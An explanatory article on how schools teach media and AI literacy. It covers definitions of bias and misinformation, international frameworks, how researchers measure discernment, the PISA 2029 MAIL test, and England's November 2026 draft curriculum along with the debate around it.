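# School curricula on AI, bias and disinformation, and whether they make children media-literate

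## What media literacy and AI literacy mean, and how they are measured

Media literacy is the ability to find, understand, judge and make media messages, and schools in some countries have taught it for decades. In the 2020s governments began to add lessons on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems work, why their outputs can be unfair to some people, and how anyone can use them to produce convincing false text, pictures and video. England included this content in the draft national curriculum it published in November 2026. Finland, China, the United Arab Emirates, India and several American states also have requirements or programmes. Researchers have run experiments, in classrooms and online, to test whether this kind of teaching makes people better at telling true from false.

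A government-set curriculum is an official statement of what pupils should learn, usually arranged by subject and age. Only part of it is law. In England, the binding part is the programme of study, which sets out what schools must teach in a subject. It is divided into age bands called key stages: KS1 covers ages 5 to 7, KS2 7 to 11, KS3 11 to 14 and KS4 14 to 16. Schools may ignore the accompanying passages marked as non-statutory, model lessons, textbooks and advice to teachers. Other countries make different parts binding, and the United States has no national curriculum. A report that a country "teaches AI from age six" may therefore refer to a legal duty, a recommendation or a set of free teaching slides.

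A binding curriculum requirement does not guarantee that teachers will teach a skill or that pupils will learn it. Researchers who compare school systems therefore separate the intended curriculum (what the document requires) from the implemented curriculum (what teachers do in lessons) and the attained curriculum (what pupils know or can do afterwards). A requirement to "evaluate online sources" can lead to a term of practice in one school and a single assembly in another, and pupils may learn little even from the term of practice. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), the draft plan for an international test of these skills, identifies two obstacles: many schools lack devices, and many teacher training programmes leave out media literacy.

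### The terms, and the two meanings of "bias"

AI literacy means knowing roughly how AI systems work, using them sensibly and judging their outputs and effects. It overlaps with media literacy but isn't the same. A pupil may judge a newspaper article very well and have no idea why her phone showed it to her. The reason usually involves a recommender algorithm, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees. Another pupil may be able to explain how a chatbot learns from its training data and still fall for a hoax. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues treat the two literacies as dependent on each other because media literacy alone doesn't cover how software filters and generates messages, and AI literacy alone tends to become a technical subject that leaves out how those messages affect people.

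Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention of the person who shares it. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. A campaigner who posts a faked photograph of a flooded polling station to keep voters at home is spreading disinformation, while an aunt who forwards it to her family without meaning to deceive them is spreading misinformation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a review of studies, uses "misinformation" only for falsehoods that their makers did not mean to be harmful, which excludes the faked photograph. The broader definition suits schools better because pupils can often check whether a post is true but can seldom find out what its maker intended.

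AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video made by an AI system, including deepfakes that imitate real people. It need not be false. For example, a charity may illustrate an accurate leaflet with a generated picture. A genuine photograph can also mislead people if its caption gives the wrong date. A lesson on spotting AI images teaches pupils about where a picture came from, but a picture's origin does not show whether the claim attached to it is true.

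"Bias" is the most confusing of these terms because it has two meanings in this field, and curricula often confuse them. Source bias is a slant in how a person or outlet selects and presents facts. For example, a newspaper is biased if it reports every crime by an immigrant but few by anyone else, even if each report is accurate. Algorithmic bias is systematic error or unfairness towards some groups or cases in a computer system's outputs. For example, a face-recognition system is biased if it misidentifies people of one skin colour more often than others, even if nobody intended it to.

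Source bias and algorithmic bias call for different checks. A pupil can start checking a single article for source bias by looking up who publishes it, who pays for it, and how other outlets covered the same event. Algorithmic bias does not show in a single output. Suppose a face-recognition system makes a false match for 1 person in 1,000 in one group and for 1 in 100 in another. A pupil who tries it on herself will almost certainly get a correct answer, whichever group she belongs to. The gap appears only when someone counts the errors in each group over thousands of cases. Practice with newspapers does little to prepare her for this kind of statistical comparison.

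Vargas-Madriz and colleagues use "bias" for the slant of a message, for the skew that an AI system picks up from its training data, and for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. One ability they plan to test is judging the "purpose, bias, relevance, and credibility" of content, whether a person or a machine made it. A pupil could do well on that by spotting loaded adjectives while knowing nothing about unequal error rates in AI systems. Slant and skew can also occur together. A chatbot's summary of the news may repeat the slant of its source articles and also serve readers of some languages worse than others.

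### Two international frameworks for AI literacy

International bodies have tried to define what AI literacy should cover in schools. Their frameworks are not binding, but ministries borrow from them. The newest comes from the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that also runs international school tests. Rowe (2026) reports in a launch article, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, that they released a draft in May 2025, took comments from over 2,000 people in more than 100 countries, and launched the final version on 18 June 2026. CodeAI, formerly Code.org, supported the work.

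The OECD's summary describes AI literacy as knowledge, skills and attitudes that let learners understand how AI systems work, evaluate their outputs critically and use them "ethically and creatively". The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* describes a framework of 19 competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, with a classroom activity for each. Some activities need no AI tool.

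Judging information falls mostly under "Engage with AI", which the OECD / European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) treats as the foundation for the rest. Pupils learn to decide whether to accept, revise or reject what AI gives them. In the intermediate activity, they plan a tourist's visit to their home town and check AI-generated restaurant tips against other sources, looking for places that have closed or never existed. For another competence, on recommendations, pupils compare a music app's suggestions with a list of their own favourite songs, and at the advanced level they discuss how social media recommendations may affect voting. For a separate competence, on AI's influence in daily life, they compare "for you" pages from social media and reflect on how and why the content influences them. For a competence on language, they pick out phrases such as "AI thinks"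 and find more accurate ones.

The competence on bias covers different subjects at different levels. At the intermediate level, pupils study why face recognition performs differently across demographic groups, which is algorithmic bias in the strict sense. At the advanced level, they analyse how companies or institutions may build and use AI to serve their own interests, which is about people using a tool to slant what others see. A school could teach the advanced level well without returning to error rates. Misinformation on social media appears at that level only as an example, and none of the seven competences under "Engage with AI" has it as the main subject. A country can therefore adopt the framework faithfully and still give pupils little practice at judging news.

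UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published its *AI competency framework for students* in 2024. It sets out twelve competencies, one at each of three levels (understand, apply and create) in four dimensions: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. It gives more weight to how people design and build AI systems, while the OECD and Commission framework focuses more on daily use and judgement. Neither framework is organised around judging false news, and evidence that pupils have become AI-literate in UNESCO's sense would not show that they had become better at it.

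### How researchers measure whether lessons work

The most dependable way to test a lesson is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the lesson, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to it. They often report the result as an effect size, written d, which is the difference between the average scores of the taught and untaught groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If taught pupils average 11 points on a test, untaught pupils average 10, and the standard deviation is 4, then d is 0.25. What d means depends on the test, and researchers have used four different kinds.

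Self-report is the cheapest measure. Pupils say how far they agree with statements such as "I can tell when a news story is false," but their answers record confidence rather than skill. A lesson may raise confidence without improving skill, or lower confidence by showing pupils how hard the task is. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026), which developed a media-literacy scale for use in several countries, found that objective measures predicted the ability to tell true from false better than self-ratings did. It also cites a 2021 study by Jones-Jang and colleagues in which an objective test of information literacy was associated with better detection of fake news, but self-rated media, digital and news literacy were not.

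A knowledge test contains questions with right answers, such as what a recommender algorithm does or what a reverse image search is for (finding where else a picture has appeared online). It is a fair test of whether pupils took in the lesson. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because a pupil who can define a reverse image search may still forward a mislabelled photograph.

Live web tasks come closer to measuring behaviour. Pupils get a real web page and an internet connection and decide whether to trust the page, and markers score what they do and how they justify their decision. These tasks suit lessons on lateral reading, which means leaving a page to check what other sources say about whoever is behind it. They take a long time to run and mark, and the web changes between tests, so a task may get easier because a newspaper has since exposed the site. They also include an instruction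 to check the page, which teenagers don't get when they browse on their own.

In most studies of misinformation, researchers show people true and false headlines or posts and ask how credible each one is, or whether they would share it. Participants answer yes or no, or choose a point on a scale. In *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), for example, participants rated posts with pictures on four questions about credibility, each on a five-point scale. The outcome was the difference between their average rating of posts with accurate captions and their average rating of posts whose captions took the picture out of context.

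Such tests are easy to repeat with thousands of people, but *Thinking clearly about misinformation* points out that tests with many items have to use short ones, such as headlines and tweets, because people won't sit through forty articles or videos. This leaves out long, persuasive falsehoods, which may do more damage. The format also favours light interventions over ones that deal with an argument in depth. Someone also has to label every item true or false beforehand, which works for a fabricated quotation but works poorly for a correct statistic that suggests a wrong conclusion.

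### Discernment: a worked example

Researchers use ratings of true and false items to calculate discernment, which is how much more a person believes true items than false ones. For example, if a class judges ten true items and ten false ones, and pupils believe an average of 6 of the true items and 4 of the false ones, discernment is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Now suppose the class could take either of two lessons. After lesson A, it still believes 6 true items but only 2 false ones, so discernment doubles to 0.4. After lesson B, it believes 4 true items and 2 false ones, so discernment stays at 0.2. Lesson B has made the pupils more distrustful of true and false items alike, and they still judge 12 of the 20 items correctly.

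| | True items believed | False items believed | False items rejected | Discernment | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before lessons | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| After lesson A | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.4 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| After lesson B | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

A researcher who had used only the ten false items would have seen the class go from rejecting 6 to rejecting 8 after either lesson, and would have reported that A and B worked equally well. The same test would miss the benefit of a lesson C that left belief in false items at 4 and raised belief in true ones from 6 to 8. Discernment would be 0.4, as after lesson A, but the researcher would find no effect.

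How much harm lesson B does depends on how much of what pupils read outside the test is true. Half the items on the test are false. Suppose 95 per cent of a pupil's ordinary reading is true, and she responds to it as the class did to the test. Out of 100 items, she would believe 57 true ones and 2 false ones before lesson B, and 38 true ones and 1 false one after it. She would stop believing one false item and 19 true ones, some of which may be flood warnings or advice from a doctor.

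The last two columns of the table come from signal detection theory, a method for studying judgements under uncertainty. Sensitivity (d′) is z(share of true items believed) − z(share of false items believed), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The response criterion (c) is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It rises above zero as a person becomes more reluctant to believe anything.

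Despite the similar symbol, d′ is not the effect size d. It also doesn't always agree with the simple subtraction. Lesson B leaves discernment at 0.2 by subtraction but raises d′ from 0.51 to 0.59, because a given change in a share changes z more when the share is near 0 or 1. A claim that a lesson slightly improved discernment can therefore depend on which formula the researchers chose.

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* identifies the problem with Lesson B, that an intervention may lower the credibility of all information at once, as a weakness of studies that look only at belief. (Inoculation, or prebunking, means warning people about manipulation techniques before they meet them.) There is also evidence that people already lean slightly towards distrust. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis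 (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), covers 194,438 participants in 40 countries. They rated true news as much more accurate than news that fact-checkers had found false, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at doubting the false items than at believing the true ones, by 0.32 standard deviations. Both figures compare ratings of true and false news, so neither is an effect of teaching.

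The larger figure matters for schools too. If most people can already tell fact-checked falsehoods from true news when asked to, a lesson that teaches this skill may add little. The meta-analysis suggests working on people's motivation to use the skills they have. A trial with very easy false items can also make a good lesson look useless. The figure may not hold for 12-year-olds, deepfakes or falsehoods that no fact-checker has reached.

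### The PISA 2029 test

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) will soon produce country-level scores for media and AI literacy. PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, and each round adds what the OECD calls an innovative domain. For 2029 that domain is Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL). The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) will run the round in more than 90 countries and economies, and describes MAIL as the first international assessment of its kind.

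Two OECD analysts, Luis Francisco Vargas-Madriz and Mario Piacentini, drafted the MAIL framework with six academics: Catherine Adams, Samuel Greiff, Renee Hobbs, Panayiota Kendeou, Emlen Metz and Jon Roozenbeek. Hobbs has long researched and advocated media-literacy teaching, and Roozenbeek helped to develop several of the best-known prebunking games. The draft presents inoculation as a promising approach and cites research on it, including Roozenbeek's own. Some of the people designing the measure therefore have a stake in one of the methods, which is hardly surprising in a small field.

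Vargas-Madriz and colleagues divide MAIL into five competences. "Access and use" covers searching, prompting AI tools and organising what one finds. "Analyse and evaluate" covers judging content and its source. "Participate and collaborate" covers dealing with other people online, and "create" covers making media for a purpose and an audience. The fifth, "reflect and act ethically and responsibly", runs through the other four. The expert group recommends giving a quarter of the test time to "analyse and evaluate" and another quarter to "create". According to slides for the OECD's *PISA 2029 Media and AI Literacy Assessment*, the test lasts an hour, with a six-minute questionnaire, so "analyse and evaluate", the competence closest to judging true and false, would take about fifteen minutes.

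Some tasks will be short. In one, pupils decide whether they would share a given photograph or message. In another, they say whether an image is an advertisement, or whether an AI system made it, and give their reasons. There will also be long tasks inside a simulated desktop because, according to the draft, pupils' answers to multiple-choice questions in an abstract setting may not match what they would really do.

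In the draft's one long example, a pupil plays a journalist whose manager sends her a trending news story through a chat tool. She opens it in a browser, searches using her own terms and opens some of the results in new tabs. Some pages include details about their author or publisher, which she can choose to look into. She then reports whether the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, and gives the addresses of the sources she relied on and what she found there. Afterwards she may have to write a social media post with the help of a simulated AI system. The exercise is very close to a live web task for lateral reading, except that the web is probably simulated. Simulation lets every pupil see the same pages, even as the real internet changes. It also makes the search easier than a real one, because the test designers have chosen everything there is to find.

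The questionnaire will cover attitudes and habits, and may include scales for susceptibility to misinformation and for belief in statements that mislead without being plainly false. Pupils and schools will also report how much the pupils have been taught about media and AI.

Work on MAIL began in the summer of 2024, and the OECD released the draft framework in February 2026, according to Media and Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework* (2026). The managers who run the survey in each country first meet in March 2027, according to the OECD's notes for new participants. Lisa Rodgers, ACER's chief executive, says in The Educator's *World’s biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy* that the field trial will take place in 2028 and the main survey in 2029. The OECD expects to revise its descriptions of low, intermediate and high performance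 after a pilot study and the field trial. ACER listed the PISA 2025 results for release in September 2026, so on the same schedule the MAIL scores would come out in the second half of 2030.

PISA's ranking of countries on Media and AI Literacy (MAIL) cannot by itself show whether a curriculum works, though ministers will be tempted to read it that way. Piacentini and Vargas-Madriz encourage this a little in *A Vision for Media and AI Literacy in the Digital Age* when they write that PISA delivers "robust data on 'what works'", which is too strong a claim about curricula. Suppose that country X has compulsory media-literacy lessons and scores 520, while country Y has none and scores 490. X may also have better readers, and Vargas-Madriz and colleagues hold that pupils cannot think critically about media unless they read fluently. If X's lead in reading is as large as its lead in MAIL, the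 lessons may have contributed nothing. The ranking can also hide a benefit. A government that introduced lessons because its teenagers were unusually easy to fool might still have a low score in 2029, even if the lessons did a lot of good.

Timing also weakens the comparison. Pupils who are 15 in 2029 started school in about 2019, before most of the new AI requirements existed, and will have been taught a curriculum like England's late or not at all. There are no earlier MAIL scores to compare theirs with, and there may be no later ones, because the innovative domain changes each round and the OECD would have to choose to repeat this one.

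Pupils' answers to the questions about teaching are weak evidence of whether the lessons work. Within a single country, pupils who report more media-literacy lessons may score higher because the lessons worked, or because attentive pupils remember their lessons better. They may score lower if schools give the extra lessons to pupils who struggle. To measure the effect of its curriculum with PISA-style tasks, a ministry could phase the curriculum in, choose by lottery which schools start first, and test pupils in both groups before the late schools begin.

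The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA) will run a second international test slightly earlier, as part of ICILS, its computer-literacy study of pupils aged 13 to 14. In an interview published by the IEA (2025), the European Commission, which helps fund the study, describes AI tasks in the 2028 round. These tasks are in the computational thinking section, which was optional in 2023 but which all participating countries will now take. A country that joins both studies will have scores from different tests, taken a year apart by different age groups, so the difference between the scores will not measure what its pupils learned in between.

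## England: the draft national curriculum of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 England's Department for Education published draft programmes of study for every subject in the national curriculum, which ministers last overhauled in 2014. Pupils would learn about misleading content, bias, algorithms and AI-generated content from age 5 to 16, in subjects including citizenship, computing and English. Anyone may comment until 7 February 2027, according to the department's consultation page, *Education for all* (2026). The government intends to publish the final texts in summer 2027, and schools will start teaching them in September 2028.

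The government will also extend the curriculum to academies when the new version comes into force, as Disability News Service's *Schools will have to teach pupils about disability rights* (2026) explains. Academies are state-funded schools run by independent trusts, and they include most English secondary schools. The present curriculum binds only maintained schools, which local councils oversee.

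### From the Francis review to the drafts

After taking office in 2024, the Labour government commissioned Becky Francis to lead the Curriculum and Assessment Review. She was then chief executive of the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials of teaching methods in English schools. Her final report, in November 2025, found that many parts of the system worked well, with a reasonably broad curriculum and rising attainment, according to Gopal's (2026) summary in *The Lead Untangles*. She didn't call for a fresh start, but she did want schools to strengthen digital literacy at every key stage.

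The review also divided the work between subjects, according to a summary by BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain. Computing should teach most of digital literacy, and the government should state more clearly what pupils learn at each key stage. Relationships, sex and health education (RSHE) should cover online harms and responsible use of technology. Citizenship should teach pupils to evaluate online content critically, including misinformation and disinformation. In secondary schools, therefore, one teacher will often explain how a recommender algorithm works and another will discuss whether the posts it promotes are true.

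Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, gave the government's response to the review in the House of Commons on 5 November 2025. The government agreed to make citizenship compulsory in primary schools, where it is now optional. The PSHE Association (2025), which supports teachers of personal, social, health and economic education, welcomed the decision and expected the new subject to include media literacy. The review made no recommendations on the content of RSHE because the government had already issued new guidance for it.

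The timetable has since slipped. Phillipson promised schools four terms' notice, according to Parallel Parliament's *Curriculum and Assessment Review* (2025), a copy of the official record. With three terms in a school year, that would mean publishing the final texts by about Easter 2027 for a September 2028 start. The government now says it will publish them in summer 2027. Unless it does so at the start of the summer term, schools will have little more than three terms to prepare. Andy Burnham is now prime minister, and Lucy Powell is education secretary. In *Back to school 2026* (2026), published at the start of the school year, the National Centre for Computing Education told teachers to expect a draft during the autumn term and advised them not to make speculative changes before then. The draft came out with only a few weeks of that term left.

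A pupil who is now in Year 10, aged 14 or 15, will finish compulsory secondary schooling in summer 2028 and miss the new curriculum. A pupil who started secondary school in September 2026 will meet it in Year 9, the last year of KS3. The first children to go through all four key stages under it will start Year 1 in September 2028 and finish KS4 in 2039. It will therefore be more than a decade before anyone can judge the full sequence of lessons, and the technology they cover will have changed many times by then.

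### What pupils would learn at each age

The Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026), the press release announcing the changes, outlines the new content. Pupils would learn to recognise misleading content in primary school (KS1 and KS2), then to understand bias in secondary school (KS3 and KS4). They would also learn how algorithms and AI-generated content shape the information they encounter, although the Department does not specify an age for this.

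Teaching misleading content before bias makes sense up to a point. A six-year-old can compare the toy in an advertisement with the toy in the box and see that the picture was misleading, without knowing anything about a publisher's interests. Recognising a newspaper's slant is harder, because she has to know what the paper left out. But misleading content is not always easier to recognise. A seven-year-old cannot tell that a genuine photograph has the wrong date in its caption. How hard the primary lessons are will depend on the examples teachers choose.

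The review made citizenship the subject in which pupils learn to judge online content. In the overview of the Department for Education's draft, *Citizenship*, pupils "create and use different media and types of information", weigh evidence and consider different perspectives. One of the seven aims ends with "making sense of the changing media and information landscape", after several lines on vocabulary, reading and discussion. The other six cover topics such as democracy, communities, money and taking part in public life. The overview does not mention misinformation, algorithms or AI, so any requirement to teach them has to come from the more detailed text for each key stage.

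That text mixes binding and optional content, and sometimes only one verb marks the difference. Disability News Service gives an example from KS3 citizenship. Schools would have to teach pupils how to support disability rights and remove barriers, but teaching the social model of disability, the idea that barriers in society disable people, is something they "can" do and is therefore optional. Similarly, a line saying that teachers can use deepfakes as an example would let a school leave them out.

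The draft computing curriculum has a new strand for digital literacy and creative making, alongside programming, algorithms and systems. Shahneila Saeed describes it in *The Playful Classroom* (2026), a post for Digital Schoolhouse, the computing-education programme she directs for the video-games trade body Ukie. She finds the subject "far more balanced" than the 2014 version and approves of how it explains what AI is and how it works. Her main interest is in making things, which she has campaigned for more of since 2014. Schools could divide the strand's time unevenly between digital literacy and creative work. A class might spend a term designing a game and one lesson on how a video app picks the next clip.

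For English, the Department promises only that digital and media literacy will feature throughout the subject, as it will in computing and citizenship. English teachers already ask pupils to notice loaded words and work out a writer's purpose. This is useful practice for spotting bias in sources, but it helps much less with understanding recommender algorithms.

The word "bias" is ambiguous in these plans. The press release puts "spotting misinformation and understanding bias" before it mentions algorithms, so "bias" most naturally means bias in sources. The plans may also include algorithmic bias, most likely in computing. In its 2025 response to the review, the Department said that pupils would know "from a young age how computers can be trained using data", as BCS quotes it. A lesson on this could leave out bias, but a teacher could include it quite easily. For example, pupils could train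 a simple image classifier on 90 pictures of cats and 10 of dogs, test it on 20 new pictures of each, and count the mistakes separately. If it gets 1 cat and 8 dogs wrong, they have found a gap in error rates and can investigate whether the uneven training data caused it.

### What schools already teach

Much of this is less new than the announcement suggests. The current citizenship curriculum, which UNA-UK reproduces, requires schools to teach KS3 pupils to "research and interrogate evidence, debate and evaluate viewpoints". The computing programme of study took effect in 2014, before TikTok existed. It requires KS2 pupils, aged 7 to 11, to be discerning about digital content and to learn how search engines select and rank results, which is close to a lesson on recommender algorithms.

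The latest addition is the RSHE guidance, in force since September 2026. The Breck Foundation, an online-safety charity, has listed the points relevant to its work. Secondary pupils should learn about deepfakes, including their malicious uses, the harm they cause and how to identify them. They should also learn how people generate, collect, share and use data online, how advertisers and others target information, and how common misinformation and disinformation are. Schools must have regard to the guidance, so they need a good reason to depart from it. It covers academies as well as maintained schools, and may be the only national requirement on these subjects for academy pupils until 2028.

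| Topic | What schools already have to cover | What the Department has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | KS2 computing: being discerning about digital content | Recognising misleading content in KS1 and KS2 |
| Source bias | KS3 citizenship: interrogating evidence and evaluating viewpoints | Understanding bias in KS3 and KS4 |
| Recommender algorithms | KS2 computing: how search engines rank results; secondary RSHE: how information is targeted | How algorithms shape the information pupils encounter, with no age given |
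| AI-generated content | Secondary RSHE: deepfakes and how to identify them | How AI-generated content shapes that information, with no age given |
| Algorithmic bias | Nothing explicit in citizenship or computing | Possibly part of "understanding bias" |

The biggest legal changes are that citizenship becomes compulsory in primary schools and that academies have to follow the curriculum. A maintained secondary school that already teaches citizenship well may only get new examples and a clearer list of what to teach, but an academy that has dropped the subject will have to find a teacher and time in the week.

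RSHE also approaches AI-generated content differently from the new plans. It treats deepfakes as a danger to the people they depict and the people they deceive. The announcement is about how AI-generated content affects the information pupils see, including accurate AI-written news summaries as well as faked videos. Pupils need both approaches, and a school could easily assume that its RSHE lesson on deepfakes covers the whole subject.

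### The computing GCSE

GCSEs are the exams that most pupils in England take at 16. The Department for Education plans to replace the computer science GCSE with a broader one in computing, which keeps programming and adds practical skills in data, AI and making digital products. Saeed reports that the draft includes digital creativity in the core and offers extended options in digital creativity and data science. The Department's *New curriculum makes school unmissable and builds vital skills* (2026) says that revised GCSEs will be phased in from September 2029. Since GCSE courses usually last two years, pupils are unlikely to sit the new computing exam before summer 2031.

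Algorithmic bias would fit well in a data science option, but few pupils would study it there. Saeed says that two thirds of schools offer GCSE computer science and that girls make up about 23 per cent of those who take it, equivalent to roughly 5 per cent of all the girls who took GCSEs last year. She expects the broader course to attract more girls, and it may, but it would still be optional, so some pupils would not take it.

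The National Centre for Computing Education says that all schools, including academies, will have to teach computing at KS4 from September 2028, whether or not a pupil takes the GCSE. The English language GCSE, which almost every pupil takes, is also among the first subjects being revised. If ministers want an exam that rewards 16-year-olds for judging a source, they could reach far more of them through English than through computing.

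Rebecca Eynon, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, supported the 2025 reforms but argued that schools should be more ambitious and help pupils to shape the future of AI, not just use it passively (Eynon, 2025). The new GCSE goes some way towards this for pupils who choose it. Her point also applies to the compulsory lessons, because a pupil who learns only to be wary of an AI system's output may never ask who decided how the system should work.

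### Teaching misinformation under the impartiality rules

Lessons on misinformation soon raise political issues, and English law limits how teachers may handle them. The Education Act 1996 forbids schools to promote partisan political views in the teaching of any subject. Schools must also take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views on political issues. Similar rules apply to academies. Balance doesn't require schools to give falsehoods equal time. In 2022 guidance, the Department told schools that they need not present unsubstantiated claims that humans are not changing the climate, but it treated the choice of climate policies as potentially political.

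Suppose a class looks at a viral post claiming that crime in a city has doubled under its mayor, when official figures show a rise of 5 per cent. The teacher can say that the post is false. But parties may disagree about whether the mayor's policies caused the rise, and about whether police records or a survey of victims is the better measure, so she has to present more than one view on those questions. The line between factual and political questions isn't always so clear, and a cautious teacher may avoid political examples and use something like a hoax about sharks instead.

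Her choice of examples can also slant a course. If eight of the ten false claims in it come from supporters of one party, the course may be slanted even if every correction is accurate. That would be the kind of source bias pupils are supposed to be learning about. But the imbalance could also reflect what was circulating that month, and the law gives her no formula for telling the difference.

The Current Affairs Education Commission, a group that promotes discussion of the news in schools, has called on the government to update its impartiality guidance to take account of AI, according to Tes' *Helping students to spot fake news ‘harder for northern schools’* (2026). Clearer guidance would help most with cases that fall between a plain hoax and a plain difference of opinion, such as an AI-generated video that shows a politician saying invented words that roughly match their real views.

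### The dispute over core knowledge

The loudest objections to the drafts are about academic standards. Gopal reports that Laura Trott, the Conservative shadow education secretary, accused Powell of "taking a wrecking ball to school standards in this country" and of watering down core subjects. She had made a milder version of the argument in Tes in September, warning that the government's new vocational routes from age 14 risked lowering expectations for many young people (Trott, 2026). By December the language was stronger. Tes' *Burnham defends curriculum reforms branded ‘evil’ by Tories* (2026) describes an exchange between the prime minister and his Conservative counterpart over whether the plans dumb down education.

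In November 2025 Trott thanked Francis for her work but criticised the government's response to it, according to Parallel Parliament's record of her speech. She also praised ministers for keeping the phonics reforms, which changed how schools teach young children to read. She said 58 per cent of six-year-olds met the expected standard in 2012, compared with over 80 per cent in 2025. This improvement also matters for media literacy, which depends on fluent reading.

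Others share parts of her concern. Michael Gove, the Conservative minister behind the last overhaul, fears schools will come to treat history, geography and languages as too demanding for working-class children. Munira Wilson of the Liberal Democrats predicts a "two-tier system" in which disadvantaged children move into vocational courses early while richer ones keep a broad curriculum. Joanna Williams, the columnist who wrote spiked's *Lucy Powell’s new curriculum is a dunce’s charter* (2026), goes further and says the sciences and humanities will lose out to "yet more political indoctrination".

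Powell replies that the choice between knowledge and skills is a false one, as she argued in September in *We don't need to choose between knowledge and skills* (Schools Week, 2026). She accepts that Gove's changes raised standards in literacy and numeracy, but argues that the world has since changed. The Department also says it has removed unnecessary content so that teachers can cover the rest in more depth.

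Both sides cite the 2025 round of PISA. England now ranks in the top ten in reading, mathematics and science, up from 25th, 27th and 16th in 2009. But Gopal notes that England's total points have stayed level and that its ranking rose mainly because other countries' scores fell. Holding steady while others decline has some value, but it is weak evidence that the 2014 curriculum raised standards and no evidence about what would happen if schools added lessons on misinformation.

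Most of the dispute concerns other parts of the package: vocational GCSEs, shorter exams and Progress 8, which the government uses to compare how much pupils improve at different secondary schools. Media literacy is still relevant to the argument, because new lessons need time that schools must take from something else, and because history is one of the subjects in which pupils practise comparing sources. The law already lets pupils drop history at 14, but a change in Progress 8 could give schools less reason to persuade them to keep it. A pupil who dropped it could miss two years of working with conflicting accounts of the same event, while gaining a few lessons on bias.

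Pepe Di’Iasio, who leads the Association of School and College Leaders, takes a position between the parties. In *Calling curriculum changes ‘evil’ is a tiresome distraction from real issues* (2026), he finds real merit in the reforms and much to debate about how schools would carry them out. Politicians have given far less attention to implementation, although it probably matters more to whether pupils learn anything.

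### The media-literacy coalition and the wait until 2028

Campaigners for media literacy have the opposite complaint from Trott's. On 6 October 2026, eight weeks before the drafts came out, dozens of charities, other organisations and academics wrote to Burnham, Powell and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. Internet Matters' *Joint letter on children’s media literacy* (2026) calls the existing plans "important foundations" and urges the government to go further. Its signatories include the Molly Rose Foundation, Barnardo's, the teachers' union NASUWT and techUK, which represents technology companies.

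They want a national framework for media and digital literacy that defines what children should know and be able to do at each stage, and how the subjects fit together. It would put transferable skills ahead of a growing list of platforms and dangers. They also want the teaching to continue after 16. The drafts meet part of this, since they contain material for every key stage up to 16, but they spread media literacy across several subjects without saying how those subjects fit together. English, citizenship and computing teachers may therefore each introduce "bias" as if for the first time and mean different things by it.

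The campaigners' other main objection is that help for schools "cannot wait until curriculum changes take effect in September 2028". They ask for fully funded training, free quality-assured resources and support for parents. The government is also lowering the voting age to 16 and planning to restrict children's access to some social media platforms, which the campaigners say makes this help more urgent. They fear a "cliff edge" when teenagers turn 16 and gain access to services they have had little preparation for.

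This is a reasonable case for starting early, but a weaker one for starting everything early, because the letter cites no trial of which lessons work. Many of the signatories also make or promote media-literacy materials, so they have a stake in the outcome as well as experience of the problem. The government could deal with part of the complaint at little cost by training teachers to use the existing RSHE guidance and computing requirements well, which would help pupils who will have left school by 2028.

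### Teacher training, time and unequal provision

The government's training promises don't match how the review divided the work between subjects. In its 2025 response, the Department promised to keep investing in the National Centre for Computing Education so that it could prepare teachers for subjects such as digital literacy and AI. The centre already offers a course, *Preparing for KS4 computing*, which covers digital literacy, generative AI and cyber security. But the review assigned the evaluation of misinformation to citizenship, and a course for computing teachers does little to prepare those who will teach it. In primary schools, one class teacher usually covers both subjects, and many of these teachers will be teaching citizenship as a compulsory subject for the first time.

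Computing has also lost teaching time. *The biggest curriculum shake-up in a decade* (2025), a blog by Craig'n'Dave, a company that sells computing resources, repeats figures from the Francis review showing that computing's share of curriculum time has dropped from 4 to 3 per cent at KS3 and from 5 to 2 per cent at KS4. In a school that teaches for 25 hours a week and 38 weeks a year, the KS3 share is now about 28 hours a year, or 45 minutes a week, down from 38 hours a year. A new digital literacy strand would have to fit into that time along with programming. At KS4, the same school would teach an average of 19 hours a year. Pupils who take the GCSE get far more, so many of the others must get very little.

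The government can require a subject without creating time for it, and schools tend to give time to what they must report. The Department plans a compulsory teacher assessment of speaking and listening at the end of primary school, in addition to the assessments of reading and writing. A Year 6 teacher with a free half-hour therefore has a stronger reason to have pupils practise a class presentation than checking a web page, unless she can combine the two.

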